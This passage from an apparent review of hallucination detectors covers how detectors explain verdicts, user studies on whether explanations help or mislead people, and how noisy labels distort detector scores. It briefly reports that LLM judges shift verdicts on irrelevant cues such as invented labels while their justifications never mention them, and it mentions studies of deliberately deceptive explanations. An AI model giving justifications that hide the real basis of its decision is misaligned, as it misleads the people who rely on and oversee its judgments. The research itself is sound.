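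False alarms were often about facts the models could have deduced from the document. In other cases, the models flagged omissions from the summary, although they were instructed to check only what it contained. Free text makes this mistake possible, because a detector that can only mark words in the summary cannot mark an omission.

### Corrected answers and knowledge graphs

To correct an answer, a detector has to find the right fact as well as the wrong one. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *HalluClean*, use a series of prompts to a single language model:

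1. **Plan.** The model reads the task and writes a plan for checking the text.
2. **Reason.** It follows the plan step by step.
3. **Judge.** It reads its own reasoning and answers yes or no to whether the text contains a hallucination.
4. **Revise.** If the answer is yes, it rewrites the text using the same reasoning.

In one example, one text says that a flying accident in 1944 cut short the career of the pilot Gordon Gollob, and another says it was a car accident in 1943. The model plans to compare the details, finds that the accident and the year both differ, and changes the second text to match the first. The comparison shows that the texts conflict but doesn't show which one is right.

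Zhao and Zhang tested HalluClean on questions from HaluEval, using GPT-3.5 without outside evidence. F1 was 67.8%, compared with 33.5% when they only asked the model for a verdict. Accuracy rose much less, from 59.3% to 66.5%. If half of the answers were wrong, which fits the reported scores, HalluClean flagged about 70% of the wrong answers and 38% of the right ones, while the simple prompt flagged about 20% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. Much of the gain in F1 therefore came from flagging more answers, both right and wrong. Adding background passages raised HalluClean's accuracy to 82.3%.

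The revisions removed 72.5% of the hallucinations, according to GPT-4o-mini. But the success rate for revisions, which requires the new answer to closely resemble the reference, was only 25.5%. A model can remove an error by writing something vaguer or by introducing another error that the checker misses. Some correct answers may also fail the resemblance test because they are worded differently. In dialogue the two rates were much closer, at 89% and 83%.

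*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) builds explanations by comparing knowledge graphs. A language model turns the answer into triples such as "France, capital, Rome", and a program gathers related triples from Wikidata. If the two graphs are too dissimilar overall, the program flags the answer. It then looks for pairs of triples that match in two parts and differ in the third, such as "Rome" in the answer and "Paris" in Wikidata, and lists the changes that would make them agree. A language model writes up that list as a contrastive explanation, which gives both the wrong fact and the one that should replace it.

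This works best when the database stores the disputed fact directly. Wikidata is more likely to list the length of each mountain range than to record which is longer, so the program might find no match for "Pyrenees, longer than, Alps".

As a detector, KEA Explain had an F1 of 0.841 on Manakul and colleagues' GPT-3 biographies, where flagging every sentence would score 0.844. Its explanations looked more promising in a small test of 20 faulty summaries, which were checked against their source articles instead of Wikidata. The explanations averaged 4.85 out of 5 for the most severe inconsistencies, 4.15 for the middle group and 3.15 for the mildest. Haskins and Adams suggest that subtle errors produce fewer conflicting triples, giving the language model less to explain.

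### When the explanation argues against the verdict

KEA Explain bases its verdict on how similar the whole graphs are, so it can flag an answer even when it finds no conflicting pair of triples to explain why. A verdict and its explanation can also fail to match whenever separate systems produce them.

In *SLM Meets LLM*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose such a design for services that need fast verdicts. A small classifier checks every answer, and a large model, GPT-4 Turbo, explains only the ones the classifier flags. If the classifier flags 24 of 100 answers, the large model runs only 24 times. But the large model may disagree with the classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags "The Alps are longer", GPT-4 Turbo might write that the statement is correct, and the user would see a warning next to an explanation that contradicts it.

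To study such cases, Hu and colleagues took about 9,700 examples from four datasets and treated them all as flagged, although more than half contained no error. They compared three prompts for GPT-4 Turbo. With the first, the model only had to explain the error. With the "fallback" prompt, it could answer "UNKNOWN" if it found no error. With the "categorized" prompt, it had to choose from twelve categories, the last of which was for supported text. Human annotators then marked the explanations that contradicted the verdict.

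With the fallback prompt, GPT-4 Turbo used "UNKNOWN" in only 8% to 42% of the cases where its explanation contradicted the verdict, depending on the dataset. With the categorized prompt, it chose the last category in at least 99.7% of such cases. Removing the cases where it chose that category left contradictions in only about 0.1% to 1% of explanations. This success is partly built into the method, because choosing the last category means disagreeing with the verdict.

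An explanation can agree with the classifier and still be wrong. With the categorized prompt, GPT-4 Turbo objected to 61% of the classifier's false alarms on the HaluEval questions. For the other 39%, it gave a reason for calling a correct answer wrong. It also objected to about 7% of the flags on answers that were wrong.

The large model therefore acts as a second detector. Suppose a classifier flags 24 answers, 16 wrong and 8 right. At the HaluEval rates, removing the flags that GPT-4 Turbo rejects would leave about 15 wrong answers and 3 right ones, raising precision from 67% to about 83%. The service would still have to decide what to do with the six disputed answers. Hu and colleagues suggest withholding the disputed text or using the disagreements to improve the classifier.

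Contradictions also occur when the same model writes the verdict and the explanation. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a check in which GPT-4o reads each verdict and its rationale and labels the pair as consistent, contradictory or unclear. GPT-4o is instructed not to judge the code itself, so its opinion of the code should affect the label less.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, uses an entailment model to infer a verdict from each rationale. The inferred verdict matched the judge's own 86.9% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, with each kind of verdict given equal weight. For human annotators, it matched only 82.7% of the time, so either people also write rationales that don't fit their labels, or the entailment model infers the wrong verdict from some of them. Claude Sonnet 4's rationales covered more of the human reasoning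 than any other judge's, even though they matched its verdicts less often than Gemini's did.

When a judge's verdict was wrong, its rationale still implied that verdict 65.8% of the time. A filter that removes explanations that contradict the verdict would therefore miss most of these errors.

### Does the explanation reflect how the detector decided?

An explanation can be true and support the verdict without being the real reason for it. Suppose a detector has learned that very short answers are usually wrong. It flags "The Pyrenees" because the answer is short, then writes that the Alps are longer. The explanation is correct, but the detector would also flag "The Alps". Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its verdict. This differs from an answer's faithfulness to its source.

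In the design by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo receives the text and the classifier's verdict, but not how the classifier reached it. Its explanation can give good reasons for doubting the text, but they would match the classifier's reasons only by coincidence.

Researchers can look for hidden influences on a single model's verdicts by changing something that shouldn't matter. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), LLM judges chose between responses with invented labels. On one dataset, labelling a response as written in 2025 instead of 1950 shifted GPT-4o's verdicts towards that response by 16%, and Gemini's by 4%. None of the justifications mentioned the labels. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), every model tested was also sensitive to irrelevant cues, and few justifications mentioned them.

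Even with a shift of 16%, the label probably made no difference for many pairs, and the stated reason may have been the real one. But someone reading a single justification can't tell whether it belongs to one of those pairs.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges. In most of the experiments, the judges compared two paraphrases with the same content, so neither deserved to win. Labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older program. The researchers first showed the judges swapped labels, then revealed the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the texts had stayed the same.

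The explanations also changed in cases where the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues report an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their formula would give that result only if the explanations had strongly negative similarity scores, which is implausible for two short texts about the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. They also measured how often the explanations leaned towards the label's description. The highest score was about 0.43, below the 0.5 that an even split would give, so this is weak evidence that the labels shaped the wording.

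The proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge write notes with quotations before it chooses. The judge can't edit the notes afterwards and must base its scores and ranking on them. Judges using this method changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after learning the true labels. They also declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases when they saw no labels, while the ordinary prompt produced almost no ties. A tie is the right verdict on two equivalent summaries, but some of the stability may come from the judges having few preferences to change.

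These experiments are about choosing the better of two texts, so they are indirect evidence about detectors of factual error. A judge that compares an answer with a clear reference may be less influenced by irrelevant factors than one that chooses between equally good summaries.

When written rules determine a decision, researchers can compute the real reasons and compare them with the explanation. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested how well 20 language models explained why rule systems had denied requests, including applications for public housing and student aid. In most tests, the models could read the rules. Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of explanations named a real reason.

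An explanation can give a real reason for a refusal but leave out another. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone would have ruled it out. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced them and applied again, it would be refused again. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one real reason in full, 37% would leave an applicant who fixed only the stated problems facing another refusal. The strongest models did much better, and asking for every applicable rule helped the weaker ones.

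When an answer contains several factual errors, an explanation can fail by covering only one of them. It gives a true reason for the detector's verdict, but a user who corrects only that error will still have a false answer.

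## How is an explanation tested, and does it help people?

Researchers score explanations in four main ways. A program can calculate the first three scores in this table, but the fourth requires an experiment with people.

| Score | What it measures | What can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | How many words the explanation shares with a stored one | Standard wording around a false name or number |
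| Grade from an LLM judge | How clear, helpful or detailed the explanation seems to a language model | Fluent invention that the judge doesn't check |
| Another model's verdict | Whether a model that reads the explanation reaches the right label | Stating the verdict without giving a reason |
| A person's verdict | Whether people judge claims or answers more accurately with the explanation | Readers who defer to a detector that is usually right |

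### Counting shared words

FactCHD's explanation score, ExpMatch, depends mostly on the words that a detector's explanation shares with the stored one. This is a problem because an explanation could get a key name wrong and still share most of its words with the stored one. In one error that Chen and colleagues discuss, ChatGPT named Afonso II's wife, Urraca of Castile, as his mother instead of Dulce of Barcelona.

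Suppose the stored explanation is "The mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, was Dulce of Barcelona", which has 14 words. Here are the scores for two other explanations, counting single words:

| Explanation | True? | Words | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, was Urraca of Castile." | No | 14 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
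| "Sancho I married Dulce of Barcelona, and Afonso was their son." | Yes | 11 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The first explanation differs from the stored one only in the mother's name. It is false, yet it scores more than twice as high as the true paraphrase. The same error would lower the score even less in a longer explanation. If the false explanation and the stored one shared another 36 words, the F1 would be 48/50, or 0.96.

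Chen and colleagues gave the factual part of the explanation more weight and reached the same conclusions about the models. But reweighting can't solve this problem, because the false name is in the factual part. An entailment model would be more suitable, since it could detect that the two names contradict each other.

### Scores from other models

An LLM judge can also detect when two differently worded explanations mean the same thing. Whether it detects the false name depends on its knowledge and instructions. FaithLens's explanations were graded on readability, among other things, but a readability grade would be the same whether the sentence contained the correct name or the false one.

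The "novice" model in FaithLens's training reward comes closer to testing whether an explanation is useful. But it is a poor substitute for a human reader, because it may be able to identify Afonso's mother without the explanation that most people would need.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of whether justifications help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Invented numbers show how this differs from persuasion. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right. With one style of justification, readers accept 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. With another, they accept 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The first style scores higher on plain accuracy, 83% to 80%, because most answers are right. The second scores higher on balanced accuracy, 80% to 55%.

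The same paper reports that making justifications more useful in this sense required outside information suited to the subject, not just more persuasive writing.

### How readers do without a detector

People need help partly because they respond to how an answer sounds. Radboud University's research page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises a study in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The ratings suggest that good style can make up for false content, though they don't show how many errors the users noticed.

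Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar also found that people trusted a chatbot more if it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Liao and Sundar suggest that options for verifying the answers may restore some scepticism.

Even a warning without reasons can help. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested 419 people and found that a warning lowered belief in hallucinated content but not in genuine content. To justify the extra reading, an explanation should therefore work better than a warning alone.

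### When a wrong explanation is convincing

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations with evidence in an experiment with 80 paid crowdworkers. (A different team made FaithLens.) Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of statements that people wrote using Wikipedia to fool others. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

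The participants were in five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim, a third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict, and a fourth saw both. The fifth saw "contrastive" explanations, in which ChatGPT argued that the claim was true and, separately, that it was false.

ChatGPT had the same ten paragraphs when it wrote its explanations. The verdicts in its ordinary explanations were right for 78% of the claims. The table shows the participants' accuracy when those verdicts were right and when they were wrong.

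| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Contrastive explanations | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, people were accurate 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with paragraphs and 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT. They took 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

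The explanations raised agreement with ChatGPT's verdict whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the group that saw only the claims, agreement rose from 61% to 87% when the verdict was right and from 51% to 65% when it was wrong. The evidence paragraphs raised agreement with right verdicts to 79% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 46%. With 16 people in each group, the drop from 51% to 46% could easily be chance. Still, the evidence seems to have moved people towards the truth, rather than towards ChatGPT's verdict as the explanations did.

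Participants who saw explanations were also less accurate (74%) than ChatGPT itself (about 78%). Their rise from 59% to 74% therefore doesn't show that they checked the reasoning, because copying ChatGPT's verdict every time would have raised their accuracy more.

The participants' comments help explain the results. Many found the explanations convincing, especially those that quoted the paragraphs, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

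When people overcame a wrong explanation, it was most often because they noticed that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). For example, one claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant noted that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

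Methods that make explanations match their verdicts may have a drawback. If a detector gives a consistent reason for a wrong verdict, the reader loses a useful clue that the verdict is wrong. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often than the 2023 version of ChatGPT did, so their errors may be harder to spot.

People also rejected correct explanations, mostly because of their own beliefs or guesses. One participant who had toured Alcatraz thought they remembered that inmates could earn time in a music room, and accepted the claim even though ChatGPT had correctly called it false.

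### Arguments for both sides

Contrastive explanations reduced over-reliance, people's tendency to accept wrong advice. When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people's accuracy was 56% with contrastive explanations and 35% with ordinary ones. When ChatGPT was right, their accuracy was lower with contrastive explanations, at 73% compared with 87%. Because ChatGPT was right on 78% of claims, people's overall accuracy with contrastive explanations was about 69%, lower than with ordinary explanations or paragraphs.

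The method fails when the model invents facts to support the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers. When arguing against the claim, ChatGPT correctly ranked Torre fifth, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia. A reader who saw only these two arguments could not check either number.

In 42% of their comments, participants in this group wrote that they had chosen the more convincing side. In another 27%, both arguments supported the same answer. For example, one false claim was that the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane* had sold for over a hundred thousand dollars. ChatGPT wrote in both arguments that there was more than one sled. Part of the benefit therefore came from ChatGPT's failure to argue for the wrong side, and a more capable model might argue for it convincingly.

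### Adding evidence and marking passages

When ChatGPT was right, people who saw both the paragraphs and the explanation tied for the highest accuracy with those who saw only the explanation. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both were 43% accurate, which was better than with the explanation alone but worse than with the paragraphs alone. Their overall accuracy works out to about 77%, the highest of the five groups.

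Si and colleagues found no significant improvement from the combination over paragraphs alone, and they conclude that it has no extra benefit. This conclusion seems too strong, because a comparison between groups of 16 could easily miss a real difference of 4 points. The combination took 2.7 minutes per claim, longer than either part alone.

Evidence can mislead people too. The ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, and people did worse when some of it was missing. One participant looked for evidence of the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. They found only a couple of tours and nothing about eleven, but still judged the claim true. ChatGPT had correctly explained that the paragraphs listed several tours but didn't support the number.

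The interface also highlighted keywords in the paragraphs, and some participants said they based their decisions on the highlighted parts. Keyword highlighting helps people find relevant text. Other tools explain a model's verdict by highlighting the words that most influenced it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which these explanatory highlights did little to help people judge claims but could lead them to follow wrong advice.

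### Newer experiments with evidence

Two studies from 2026 agree that people benefit from seeing the source, but they disagree about the danger of adding an explanation.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check details that a model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. For example, the location given for a study in Scotland might be "Alberta, Canada". Participants saw the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer by keyword, or an explanation from a language model.

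Both shorter forms saved time. People judged the answers about as accurately with the three paragraphs as with the whole article, but with the explanations they accepted more answers and missed more errors. The researchers also found early signs that over-reliance was worse for complex answers, where reading the full source may be better.

The result for the paragraphs is encouraging because the search query included the model's answer, so even when the answer was wrong, the search looked for paragraphs that resembled it. But the test put explanations at a disadvantage, because the model was prompted to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected anyway. A detector that can decide whether an answer is wrong should be less misleading. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against letting a chatbot defend its own answers than against explanations from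 a separate checker.

Warren and colleagues showed 208 crowdworkers eight claims each. Each claim came with a model's verdict, its level of certainty and two evidence documents they could click to open. One group also saw explanations of the verdict, and another saw explanations of why the model was uncertain, such as a conflict between the two documents. A control group got no explanation, only the verdict and certainty restated as text.

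Participants in every group said the evidence was the most useful source of information. They used it less often when they had an explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed weak or flawed. They tended to use the explanations if they trusted the system more, and the evidence if they trusted it less. Many participants tried to judge how reliable the documents were, although the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

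In this experiment, explanations didn't increase over-reliance compared with the control group, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the study. People often used the documents to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

The difference from the 2023 experiment may come from how easy the evidence was to use. Two documents are less work than ten paragraphs averaging 188 words each. Warren and colleagues' participants also faced a different decision. They chose between using the model's prediction and doing more research, so they could reject doubtful advice without knowing the right answer.

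The researchers chose this design after a small pilot study in which people often read the evidence and ignored the model. The design makes the experiment a better test of when people accept advice than of how accurately they judge claims. The control group also saw the model's verdict, so the comparison can't show how much over-reliance the verdict itself causes.

### When explanations help people correct a model

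Explanations can help people improve on a model's answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from a model that was right 60% of the time.

| Support | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's prediction only | 48.5% |
| Prediction with probabilities | 47.0% |
| Prediction with an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
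| Prediction with a language model's explanation | 72.5% |

Only the group shown the language model's explanations scored higher than the model's own 60%, so copying its answers can't explain their result. This group was also the best at recovering from the model's wrong predictions. People shown the prediction alone recovered from only 27.5% of them.

The kind of task probably explains much of the difference from the fact-checking experiments. An LSAT question usually contains the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. An explanation of who Afonso II's mother was gives the reader nothing to check it against unless it comes with a source. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone, because they don't help people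 verify the answer.

The MIT Media Lab studied deliberately deceptive explanations and found that noticing logically invalid statements could sometimes help people recognise when a system was misleading them. People who were confident in their own knowledge were sometimes more influenced by the misleading reasoning. Checking the logic does not catch every false explanation, because an explanation can be logically valid and still have a wrong name or date.

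### Should a detector show explanations or only evidence?

The main arguments for explanations are speed and average accuracy. Si and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of when explanations are better than paragraphs. If the detector is right with probability p, people's expected accuracy is:

With an explanation: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

With paragraphs: 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 0.70. Above that, explanations give higher average accuracy. This assumes that people respond to a better detector as they did to ChatGPT in 2023, which may not be true, but it shows what is at stake. For a detector that is right 95% of the time, the results for 1,000 claims would be:

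| What people see | Wrong verdicts they avoid, out of 50 | Claims they misjudge although the detector is right, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 18 | 124 |
| Paragraphs | 27 | 200 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 22 | 124 |

People who see only the paragraphs avoid more of the detector's mistakes but make many more of their own, partly because they don't see its verdict. People who see the paragraphs along with the explanation avoid a few more wrong verdicts than those who see only the explanation, without making more mistakes elsewhere, though this improvement could be due to chance.

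Showing only evidence makes the most sense when the detector's remaining errors could do serious harm. An explanation that makes those errors easier to accept undermines a doctor or lawyer who is there to catch them. Evidence also lets a reader notice that a source is old, unreliable or about something else.

However, evidence only helps if people read it. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which participants opened at least one of the linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people kept relying on a chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. Some always checked its answers and others never did. A page of links would do little for people who never check, but a short explanation might at least tell them what is wrong.

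Another option is to make people think first, but this takes effort. The researcher Valdemar Danry, discussing a one-month study of AI help with judging news, told MIT News that systems that give direct answers are more likely to make people rely on them, while those that ask questions are better at teaching people to judge for themselves. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites earlier work in which methods that force people to think made them accept wrong advice less often but didn't make them better at deciding when to rely on the model.

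Si and colleagues suggest showing an explanation when it is likely to be right and the paragraphs when it is likely to be wrong. This would save time on easy cases, but it needs a reliable estimate of the detector's confidence. If the detector is wrong but its estimated confidence is high, the user would see only the misleading explanation.

For most uses, it is probably better to show the verdict, a short explanation and the deciding passage together, with the source's name and a link to the full text. The passage should be visible without a click.

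## Can the labels be trusted?

A detector's score shows how often the detector agrees with the reference labels, so errors in the labels become errors in the score. Labels come from people who check each answer, programs that measure how similar an answer is to a stored reference, or LLM judges that compare the two.

These methods can disagree even about a simple answer. A study by Valjakka and colleagues at the University of Helsinki includes the question of which city the River Yarra flows through, with the reference answer "Melbourne". A model named Melbourne and added that it is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. Two people labelled this answer correct. GPT-5-mini, instructed to flag anything the reference didn't support, labelled it a hallucination. Many similarity rules would also reject it, because 18 of its 19 words are missing from the reference.

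### 900 answers labelled by hand

To find out which automatic labels match human judgment, the Helsinki researchers drew 300 questions roughly equally from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, giving 900 question–answer pairs.

One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, a standard that allows an answer to add true information that isn't in the reference. If the reference didn't settle a point, the annotator could check Wikipedia or other web sources. The annotator could also use AI tools, but not as the only basis for a label. By these labels, 401 answers were wrong, and error rates ranged from 38% for Gemma to 51% for Mistral.

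A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers. The two annotators agreed on 271 of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88). Agreement was lowest on TruthfulQA, with a kappa of 0.69. Some of its questions, such as whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, have no clear answer.

### Similarity rules and strict entailment

The most common similarity rule uses ROUGE-L, the measure of shared word sequences that is also part of FactCHD's explanation score. If the reference is a single word and a correct answer of n words contains it, the usual F1 version of the score is:

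ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1)

The answer about the Yarra gets 2/20, or 0.10. Valjakka and colleagues list the cut-offs that studies of detectors have used. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3, while Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) require at least 0.5 in their main experiments. With a one-word reference, a correct answer passes the lower cut-off only if it has at most five words, and the higher one only if it has at most three.

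False answers can pass if they reuse the reference's wording. For another question, the reference is "Greek and Roman statues were painted in vibrant hues". The false answer "Greek and Roman statues were not painted" would score 0.75.

The Helsinki researchers tried to improve the similarity rules by tuning each cut-off on two thirds of the human labels and testing it on the rest. ROUGE-L still had a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.47, depending on which model wrote the answers. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words instead of the words themselves, had a kappa of 0.32 to 0.49.

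The best cut-offs for ROUGE-L were about 0.03 for Mistral and 0.07 for the other two models, far below the published values of 0.3 and 0.5. At these low levels, the rule flags only answers that share almost no words with the reference. It missed 195 of the 401 wrong answers and wrongly flagged 63 correct ones. With answers this long, most errors at the published cut-offs would probably be correct answers flagged as wrong. Those cut-offs make more sense for models that answer in a word or two.

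Strict entailment had the opposite problem. With the reference as the premise and a cut-off of 0.5, an entailment model missed only six wrong answers but flagged 468 of the 499 correct ones, which is hardly better than flagging everything. Its kappa was 0.05 or less for each of the three models' answers.

Part of the problem may be that the entailment model's input didn't include the question. The word "Melbourne" alone doesn't entail that any river flows through the city. Merging the question and the reference into one statement would fix this, but that statement still wouldn't entail the remark about Victoria.

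### How one instruction changes the labels

The study also tested seven LLM judges with different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and it forbids outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt explains that a detail can be absent from the reference without contradicting it.

The table shows each judge's total errors on all 900 answers, measured against the main annotator's labels. A false alarm is a correct answer that the judge flagged, and a miss is a wrong answer that it passed.

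| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: false alarms | Faithfulness prompt: misses | Factual prompt: false alarms | Factual prompt: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 61 | 51 | 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 48 | 95 | 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

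With the faithfulness prompt, every judge made more false alarms than misses. GPT-5.4 was the most extreme, flagging 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 correct ones, so its kappa with the human labels was 0.02. With the factual-correctness prompt, its kappa on the same answers rose to 0.62. It also rose from 0.31 to 0.78 on Llama's answers and from 0.24 to 0.77 on Gemma's.

Claude Opus 4.7's kappa on Mistral's answers was nearly the same with both prompts, at 0.69 with the faithfulness prompt and 0.71 with the other. It seems to have accepted many true additions even when instructed to use only the reference.

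If the aim is strict faithfulness, GPT-5.4 may have followed the instructions more closely than Claude did, so this result doesn't make it the worse judge. The researchers have no human labels for faithfulness, so they can't check which model was closer. The result shows that two strong models can apply the same definition of hallucination very differently, and that a researcher who doesn't compare the models' labels with human ones may not notice.

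The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have explained the improvement. To test this, the researchers wrote a short and a structured prompt for each standard and ran all four with GPT-5-mini. The figures are kappas over all 900 answers.

| Standard | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

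Most of the difference came from the standard. The short factual-correctness prompt had no decision tree but included the rule "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." A third version of the factual-correctness prompt added rules for unusual cases but brought no consistent gain.

Judging factual correctness takes more knowledge than judging faithfulness, because a judge has to recognise that an added date or name is false. This may be why every judge missed wrong answers more often. With the factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 260 of the 401 wrong answers, although it had labelled all six simple practice cases correctly. A few easy examples are therefore a poor test of whether a model can label a dataset.

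### Removing true but unnecessary details

Valjakka and colleagues directly tested whether additional details cause false alarms. They took 140 answers that both annotators had labelled correct and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer from each. The model couldn't add, change or reorder words. People then compared the shortened answers with the originals and rejected two that had lost the core answer.

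The remaining 138 answers shrank from an average of 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini judged both versions with the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the full answers (53%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23%). In 45 cases it flagged the full answer and accepted the short one, as it did with the answer about the Yarra. The reverse happened in four cases.

Extra detail therefore causes many, but not all, of the false alarms. GPT-5-mini still rejected nearly a quarter of the short answers, even though people had found nothing wrong with the full versions.

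### How close the best judges come to people

With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5-mini each disagreed with the main annotator on 12% to 14% of answers. The second annotator disagreed with the main annotator on 10% of a smaller sample. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that automatic methods agree with people substantially less than people agree with each other, but for these three judges that seems true mainly of long answers.

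A limit of 96 or 128 tokens per answer cut off 258 of the 900 answers. About three quarters of these answered TruthfulQA questions. The kappas in the table measure agreement with the main annotator.

| Labeller | Complete answers | Cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Second annotator | 0.83 | 0.75 |

On complete answers, the best judges nearly match the second annotator. Incomplete answers are probably harder to judge because they are long, not because the ending is missing. The three judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of answers with at most 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers with 96 tokens or more.

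Some of the judges' apparent errors may be the main annotator's mistakes. The two annotators gave different labels to 29 of 300 answers. If each answer has one correct label, at least one annotator was wrong each time. If both were equally likely to be wrong, these disagreements alone imply that the main annotator mislabelled about 5% of the answers. At that rate, a perfect judge would appear to make more than 40 errors on the full set. The researchers didn't settle the disagreements or use the second annotator's labels in the main results.

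Long answers are hard for people to check, too. One answer about ancient statues adds that painters used a technique called "flesh-toning". Both annotators passed the answer, but the researchers didn't record how often annotators looked up such details. If the detail is false, a judge that correctly flagged it would be scored as wrong.

The study also covers only English questions with short references, and the three models that wrote the answers date from 2024. Newer models make different mistakes and often write much longer answers, so the exact kappas may not apply to them.

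### What bad labels do to a detector's score

Biased labels can make a useless detector look better than a perfect one. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinations, although only 153 were wrong. Suppose a researcher used these labels to score two detectors:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags exactly the 153 wrong answers | 100% | 52% | 0.68 |
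| Flags every answer | 99% | 100% | 0.99 |

AUROC also suffers. Let p be the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, and r the share labelled right that really are right. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, then:

Measured AUROC = 50% + (true AUROC − 50%) × (p + r − 1)

For GPT-5-mini's labels with the factual-correctness prompt, p is 0.85 and r is 0.87, so a detector with a true AUROC of 90% would appear to have 79%. With the faithfulness prompt, p is 0.60 and r is 0.94, and the same detector would appear to have 72%. Errors of this kind pull every detector's AUROC towards 50% but don't change how the detectors rank. OpenHalDet's labels came from GPT-4o-mini, so its results may understate how well the detectors perform.

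The ranking of detectors can change when the labels share a bias with one of them. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, 20 are wrong, and half of each group is long. A detector that flags long answers has an AUROC of 50% against correct labels, which is no better than chance. Now suppose a similarity rule labels every wrong answer and every long answer as a hallucination. The detector flags 50 of the 60 answers with that label and none of the other 40, so its measured AUROC rises to 92%.

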